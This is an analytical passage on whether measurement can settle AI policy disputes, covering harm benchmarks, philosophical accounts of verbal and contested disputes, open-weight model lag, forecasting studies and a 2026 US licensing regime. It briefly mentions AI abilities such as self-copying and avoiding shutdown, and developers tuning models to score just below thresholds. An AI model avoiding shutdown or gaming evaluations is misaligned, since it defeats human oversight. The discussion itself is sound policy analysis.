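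| Systematized concept | One explicit definition for a given purpose | Potential harm to US teenagers, based on how common and severe a problem is, how many use the chatbot, and how far its replies fall short of competent counseling |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces scores | Scripted conversations, with an AI model grading the replies on five counseling skills |
| Measurement | The resulting scores | In suicide-attempt scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5 |

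Most of the value judgments enter when the background concept is turned into the systematized one. A parent who thinks a chatbot should give a distressed child only a helpline number would count a long, warm conversation as a failure, but this benchmark rewards empathy. Choosing the numbers also required value judgments. Experts decided, for instance, that a problem at the second-highest severity level should count 0.4 times as much as one at the highest, and the formula weights the five counseling skills equally.

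Once the definition is turned into an instrument, whether the grades track good counseling is a factual question. The AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items. They mostly disagreed when the expert had inferred an unstated meaning, which is worrying because distressed teenagers often hint at things.

GPT-5.6 Sol's final score is 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, although the two models gave inadequate replies at the same rate, 12.5%. The scores differ because the benchmark assigns ChatGPT 59% of use and Claude 3%. Dividing each model's potential harm by its number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, which reverses the ranking. A health agency deciding which company to contact first needs the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation. Yu and colleagues explain that the score is for setting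 priorities and doesn't estimate how many people come to harm.

Most safety benchmarks are less explicit. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates and only 38% based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard. HarmBench, a well-known test of how easily people can get models to misbehave, combines very different kinds of misbehavior in one success rate, so the same score can reflect different dangers.

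Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the relevant requests are. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse about 2% of requests about self-harm and 15% of requests for sexual content, and the sexual requests were over 100 times as common. By this formula, users would encounter failures on sexual content roughly 800 times as often (the paper's table has a lower figure, apparently by mistake). But someone still has to decide whether one harmful reply about self-harm is worse than 800 sexual replies.

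Even a valid score doesn't show when to act. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles and found that many came with no guidance on what result should lead someone to change or withdraw a system.

### When the number and its purpose part

A stipulated definition works as long as it covers roughly the cases people wanted it to. Sooner or later somebody finds an exception. For example, a definition based on model size would exclude a small model that can do what only large ones could do before. The definition can't settle whether it should be changed to include that model. To decide that, people have to ask what the definition was for, which requires the value judgment they had hoped to avoid.

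Revising a technical definition is often easy, because when people agree about its purpose, the revision is a technical repair. Everyone who wants SB 53 to cover the most capable models can agree to move the compute threshold once better algorithms have made it obsolete. Anthropic's repeated rewording of its threshold for automated research was mostly this kind of repair. A definition that works for three years before needing a short debate still prevents a lot of argument in the meantime.

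The problem is worse when people never agreed on the purpose and accepted the number as a compromise. Suppose legislators agree on a numerical limit on an AI company's political influence, some because they fear the company and others because they fear the government that would regulate it. The first unexpected case will divide them again. By then companies will have made plans around the limit, so it may be harder to revise than it was to agree on.

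Companies can also exploit the gap between a term and its technical definition. A developer who wants to avoid the rules can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and developers have a reason to train for a benchmark if a good score brings prestige or access to a market. Branford and Kraft describe a measure of toxic language that became a standard despite its known biases. The measure relies on an automated scoring service that is due to shut down. If "toxic" meant only what that service measures, no language could count as toxic after the shutdown.

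Who makes the revision also matters. A company that rewrites its own threshold after seeing a model's results may be correcting a mistake or changing the threshold to allow a release, and outsiders often can't tell which. A legislature has less to gain from any particular result, but it is slow. California's yearly review leads only to a recommendation, which lawmakers then have to pass, while developers release new models every few months. Congress could also set a definition first, and the review would have to follow it if it were consistent with the state law's purposes.

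The timing of revisions matters most for the gravest harms. If a building code is too weak for small earthquakes, engineers see the cracks and strengthen the code before a large one. A compute threshold might fail without such a warning, and the first clear evidence could be an attack that kills thousands of people. To avoid this, legislators have to revise the threshold before it visibly fails, relying on forecasts and a judgment about how much danger to tolerate.

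## What measurement can settle in disputes over centralized control of AI

The hope that better tests could settle who should control advanced AI rests on an argument like this:

1. People disagree about centralizing control of AI only because they disagree about how dangerous the models are.
2. Researchers can measure how dangerous a model is.
3. People who see the same measurements will come to agree about how dangerous the models are.
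4. Therefore, good enough measurements will end the disagreement about centralizing control.

Arguments of this kind sometimes work. Two engineers who disagree about closing a bridge may both want to keep people safe and differ only about the strength of a cable, in which case testing the cable would settle the dispute. But if people also disagree about centralized control of AI for reasons unrelated to danger, they may still disagree after the tests. Replacing "only" with "partly" makes the argument more plausible, but then we should expect measurement only to narrow the dispute.

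### Doing without the word "dangerous"

Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a method for finding out what people disagree about. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises only because the parties disagree about what a word means. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but he is never behind it. People who agree on these facts but disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel can only be arguing about what "go round" means.

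The method is to stop using the disputed word and see whether the parties still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute. If two people argue over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer, they can stop using "murderer" and still disagree about whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife. If they argue over whether Pluto is a planet, they may find that they disagree only about how astronomers should use "planet".

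Chalmers allows one exception. Two people may agree on every non-moral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. They can't state their disagreement without words such as "right" and "ought", but Chalmers doesn't conclude that it is verbal. He thinks they may have reached "bedrock", a real disagreement involving a concept so basic that nobody can explain the dispute in simpler terms. He accepts that some philosophers will deny that any concept is this basic.

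### Releasing the weights of a strong model

Suppose a company wants to release the weights of a model that can break into poorly defended networks. Ruth wants a licensing agency to stop the release because the model is dangerous. Owen says that it isn't dangerous and that the company should be free to release it. They agree to stop using "dangerous", along with "safe", "risky" and "threat", which would only bring the same problem back. They may still disagree about these questions:

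| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse the model? | Trials with people of different skills, and records of past attacks |
| How quickly would defenders adapt? | Data on how long organizations take to fix known flaws |
| How soon would another open-weight model match this one? | Comparisons of test scores over time |
| Would a licensing agency abuse its power? | The history of similar agencies |
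| Is it bad for one body to have lasting control of the best models, even if it uses them well? | Moral argument |
| How much misuse is worth accepting to prevent that? | Moral argument |

The question about misuse is harder to answer for open weights than for a model that a company runs on its own computers, because users can remove the safeguards and the company can't take the model back. Ruth and Owen therefore need to know what people could do with the unprotected model, and whether people who want to do harm have the computers to run it. The answer about defenders will also vary, since a bank might use the same model to find and fix flaws in its systems within days, while a small hospital with old equipment might take years.

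Whether an agency would abuse its power is also a factual question, but nobody can run a trial in which half the world licenses AI and the other half doesn't. Ruth might cite regulators that made flying safer, and Owen might cite governments that used licenses to punish newspapers. Both records are weak evidence of how an AI agency would behave.

Now suppose they agree about all the facts. They expect the release to cause 100 extra serious attacks over ten years. They also expect it to lower the chance that some government or company gains permanent control over everyone else from 3% to 2%. Ruth still opposes the release and Owen still supports it. If nothing else matters to them, Owen must think that permanent control would be more than 10,000 times as bad as one attack (100 divided by 0.01), while Ruth must think it would be less bad than that. No test of the model could show which of them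 is right.

Owen and Ruth may not even agree on why permanent control would be bad. Owen may think that nobody should be subject to a power they can't remove, however kindly it treats them, while Ruth may think that whether permanent control is bad depends entirely on what the power does. If they can't state this disagreement in simpler terms, they have probably reached what Chalmers calls bedrock.

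Owen regards concentrated power as a danger too, so if "dangerous" covers everything that either he or Ruth fears, they do disagree only about danger. But researchers then can't measure by themselves how dangerous the release is, because someone must first decide how bad permanent control would be.

Some disputes about AI differ from the one over centralized control. *Why They Disagree*, a study of discussions of AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It traces the disagreement about human extinction mainly to causal premises, such as whether people can design a complex system to behave as they intend. This is plausible because almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible. The finding gives some support to the idea that people disagree about control because they disagree about danger, but people who argue over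 whether AI will kill everyone aren't necessarily arguing over who should control it.

### When the argument is about how to use the word

Ruth and Owen can stop using the word "dangerous", but a legislature that wants to restrict some models needs a word for them. Chalmers accepts that verbal disputes can matter in such cases. If a community counts an act as torture or terrorism, its attitudes toward the act may change greatly, even if nobody has learned anything new about it.

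In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) explain why people put so much effort into such arguments. In their example, two cooks taste the same chili, and one says it's spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but in many kitchens cooks stop adding spice once they all call a dish spicy, so the argument about the word helps decide whether they add more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning that people argue about how to use a word by using it in competing ways, often without realizing it.

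The same thing can happen with words that seem to have fixed meanings. In an example from Peter Ludlow, people on sports radio argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Everyone knew how fast he was and which races he had won. They were arguing about whether "athlete" should cover horses, perhaps because they disagreed about which creatures deserve that kind of recognition.

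Like the cooks, an official and a developer can agree about every test result and still argue about whether to call a model dangerous. Both have good reason to argue about the word if calling the model dangerous means withdrawing it. More measurements won't help them much, just as a chemical analysis of the chili wouldn't help Oscar and Callie. The official and the developer would do better to argue openly about when a government should withdraw a model.

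Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. They aren't necessary because Ruth and Owen could agree to call a model dangerous only if it passes a certain hacking test and still disagree about whether anyone should stop the release. They aren't sufficient either, since two testers can negotiate over what counts as a completed run without having different values. So Plunkett and Sundell's account probably explains some of the argument over "dangerous", but not the disagreement about power.

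### Gallie and the meaning of "democratic"

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) explains why some disputes about words never end. He imagines a game like skittles, with no points, judges or final match. The champions are the team that plays best. One team concentrates on bowling fast, another on bowling straight, and others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team the true champion and try to persuade the others. They all accept that speed and accuracy matter, but they disagree about how much each one matters.

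Gallie calls a concept essentially contested if it meets five conditions:

- It credits something with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can reasonably rank these parts in different orders of importance.
- Changing circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

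He thought that no argument could resolve disputes over such concepts, but that people could still support their positions with respectable arguments and evidence. He answered the objection that the teams are really playing different games by saying that they all developed their styles by imitating the same earlier team, whose play they admire.

"Dangerous" doesn't seem to meet the first condition, because being dangerous isn't an achievement. Gallie justifies the condition by arguing that people who are praising something have a reason to insist on the description that highlights what they value, whereas if they were only describing facts, it would normally be absurd to insist on one of several descriptions that fit equally well.

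"Democratic", one of Gallie's own examples, fits much better, and both sides of the dispute over AI can claim it. Supporters of a licensing agency can argue that an elected government should make these decisions instead of a few companies, while supporters of open weights can argue that no small group should decide what everyone else may use. The licensing side cares most about accountability to voters and the open-weights side about spreading power widely, but each can see why the other's concern matters. Researchers can count how many developers exist, or how often a legislature overrules its agencies, but these counts don't show whether accountability or the spread of power is more important. This part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed about the models.

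### Whether researchers can measure danger

Testers can measure some of what people mean by danger, such as how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but somebody has to decide which abilities and harms to include. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, describe the same problem with intelligence, which they regard as a thick concept. They argue that people who define or measure such a concept build values into its boundaries and into the method of measurement.

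Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which treats other kinds of work as less important. A proposal called "Levels of AGI" was meant to provide a neutral vocabulary for comparing models. But it left out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to test, and it included abilities that people value for non-economic reasons. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that the proposal wasn't neutral.

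Measurements of danger also depend on which harms are counted. A benchmark may test hacking but not persuasion, for example, and counting only deaths leaves out a bloodless seizure of power. Ziosi and colleagues observe that planning, the first stage of risk management, determines which impacts receive attention, whom the assessors consult and how they define success. They also find no stable scientific consensus about how to manage frontier AI risks, partly because the technology changes so fast.

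However, people who disagree about which dangers matter can still accept the same hacking score. A score for one ability can answer one of Ruth and Owen's questions as long as nobody presents it as a measure of danger in general.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

How soon another open-weight model would match a new closed one is among the easiest questions to answer by measurement. Keeping a strong model's weights private protects people only until open-weight models catch up, which may take years or may already have happened.

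In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a lower figure for general ability. Using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

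The two estimates don't conflict, because one is about hacking and the other about overall scores. The hacking estimate is more relevant to Ruth and Owen. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies haven't released, so open-weight models are probably further behind the best existing models than the comparison shows. Even so, the estimates are good reason to doubt that open-weight models are two years behind or fully level.

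But Ruth and Owen may still disagree about policy even if they agree on the lag. Suppose they accept that a comparable open-weight model will appear within six months anyway. Owen may conclude that stopping this release would achieve very little. Ruth may conclude that hospitals and power companies could fix many flaws in six months, and that an agency should stop the next release too. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a US agency couldn't do that alone, and Ruth would need an international agreement.

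Part of their remaining disagreement is factual, since researchers could study how many flaws organizations fix in six months. Whether China and the United States could agree on controls is also a factual question, but nobody can measure the answer in advance.

### Whether shared evidence brings agreement

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far discussion can reduce disagreement about AI risk. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts. The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking to each other (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, March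 2024).

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same chance at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

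The groups hardly moved toward each other, and many of the people who did change their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. The skeptics, like the other group, thought "powerful AI" was very likely, defined as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Many skeptics even found their own estimates of the risk worryingly high.

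Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Both sides thought such tests mattered, since a yes would make the skeptics more worried and a no would make the concerned group less worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

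That figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. If a finding has a 10% chance of closing half the gap and otherwise changes nothing, it closes 5% of the gap on average. A test result that people consider unlikely could therefore still bring them much closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if one question could remove most of a large disagreement, people would probably disagree less already.

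Much of the disagreement between the groups came from broad assumptions that weren't specific to AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others to extinction. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. One commenter on the report objected that this needn't be a difference in worldview, since anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument to explain why it will happen. Either way, the two groups could draw different conclusions about what would happen in 2080 from the same test result.

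This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that shared measurements produce agreement. The project was small, the institute chose participants because they disagreed, and the participants mostly exchanged arguments and forecasts instead of receiving new measurements. Most of the questions can't be answered until 2030.

By contrast, when the same institute surveyed people again after the laboratory trial of novices, just over half had changed their estimates of biological risk. Outside AI, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done research with people who held rival theories. About 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group said they had learned when each theory holds. Evidence seems to change people's minds most when it bears directly on the claim they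 disagree about, and a test of today's models is only indirect evidence about 2100.

### How much evidence a policy needs

In 2025 researchers argued about the related question of what governments should do before the evidence is good. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), wanted scientific understanding, not hype, to guide policy. They also wanted policy to produce more evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

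Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), agreed that evidence is essential but warned against demanding too much of it before regulating. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The available evidence can also be one-sided, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. Casper and colleagues proposed 15 regulatory goals that would help people find and study the risks.

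The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest, since both want governments to make companies more open and to help outsiders study AI. A government could adopt these measures without deciding how dangerous AI is. The main difference is that Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policies that rest on speculation, while Casper and colleagues worry more about waiting too long. As with inductive risk, how long to wait depends on which of these mistakes is worse.

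The harm from centralizing control of AI by mistake is hard to compare with the harm from failing to centralize it, because both may be irreversible. A company can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, which is a reason to demand good evidence before a release. The same reasoning applies to creating a licensing agency, since governments rarely give up emergency powers easily. Someone who demands strong evidence only from the other side has already judged which mistake is worse.

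### How the US government came to license models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the oversight of frontier AI. As Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The agencies were then to design a framework under which developers could choose to ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The framework would let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before its release.

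The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argued that the administration would have needed an existing legal power or a new law to create a mandatory system. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nevertheless treated the benchmark as the start of a workable mandatory system, because it would let the government measure when a model had crossed a "dangerous threshold".

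Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, an existing legal power, to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI restricted access under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took OpenAI's case as a sign that the government hadn't simply singled out Anthropic.

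*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), from the legal analysis site Lawfare, reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) gives the same diagnosis, which its author had already made when Trump signed the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls this method arbitrary. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions without clear rules.

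The benchmark could make the system less arbitrary, because officials would have to compare each model with the same standard. But a measurement can settle a dispute only among people who can see it. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August without making it public. The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. If officials tell a company that its model is too capable, outsiders can't check whether they applied the same standard to its competitors.

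Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the limit, and a published test might give attackers ideas. But the government could publish the level of ability that leads to restrictions and keep only the test questions secret, or let independent assessors with security clearances check the results. Otherwise, people who distrust the government have little reason to accept its measurements.

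The benchmark also measures only hacking, so it can't show whether the government's power over AI companies is itself a danger, which many opponents of licensing fear most.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how much the government would decide, and when.

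| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

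These differences matter most when the evidence is unclear. If a developer needs approval first, as under the MONITOR Act, it can't release an advanced model until the regulator is satisfied. If the government can only block models it finds dangerous, the developer can presumably release a model while the regulator is still unsure. Two regulators with the same definition of "dangerous" and the same test results could therefore treat the same model differently.

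If a regulator could block dangerous models without binding standards, it would decide much of what "dangerous" means. Officials could respond quickly to abilities that nobody had foreseen, but companies would find it harder to predict their decisions, and courts would have less to check those decisions against. Binding standards would limit officials' discretion but could go out of date, as the computing thresholds in the state laws may.

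The SAFE AI draft's limits on how fast capabilities may grow would shift the dispute again, because they could apply even if no current model was dangerous. Supporters would have to argue that society needs time to adapt, and tests of individual models would have only a limited bearing on that claim.

### Who should decide what counts as dangerous

Opponents of a central authority fear that whoever defines "dangerous" will apply the word too broadly. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, points out that if the White House vets models before release, it can block AI companies' revenue, and an administration could use that power to demand concessions. The first concessions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech or help keep the government in power. The institute compares this to China, where the government decides which AI products people may use and what those products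 may output.

A precise definition would reduce this risk. Officials would find it harder to block a chatbot for its political opinions if the law let them block only models that had passed a published hacking test. But a definition narrow enough to prevent abuse will probably miss some new dangers, and letting officials fill the gaps would again give them power they could abuse.

Supporters of central control can reply that somebody always has to decide what counts as dangerous. Without a regulator, each developer decides for its own models. OpenAI, for example, stopped tracking persuasion under its main framework, and Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated research. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. It also wants countries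 to harmonize their standards so that they don't compete by weakening them.

Leaving release decisions to developers spreads power, but it also lets a single developer's mistake affect everyone. Suppose ten companies each have a model with the same harmful ability, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmless and releasing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A single agency with the same error rate would approve a release 10% of the time. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

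The calculation works the other way for a useful and harmless model. If an agency wrongly blocks it 10% of the time, then 10% of the time nobody gets it. If ten companies decided independently with the same error rate, all ten would have to make that mistake to keep the model from everyone, which would almost never happen. In practice their mistakes wouldn't be independent, because they use similar tests and have similar financial interests, but the difference would remain. Central control therefore prevents more mistaken releases than decentralized control does, but it also leads to more mistaken refusals. Measuring the error rates would help people choose between the two systems, but they would also have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other.

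The calculation also leaves out abuse of power, which is deliberate rather than a mistake. An agency might block a harmless model to punish a company that had criticized the government. Courts, published reasons for decisions and independent testers could make such abuse harder without giving every developer the final decision on its own models. A country could also divide the work, with one body measuring what models can do, the legislature deciding how much risk to accept and courts hearing appeals.

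Companies need similar limits if they remain in charge. Anthropic recommends that developers whose models could greatly accelerate research restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with them. It recommends this to prevent insiders from causing a catastrophe, but the advice also addresses part of Owen's fear, because even without a licensing agency, a handful of executives could hold power that voters could not take away.
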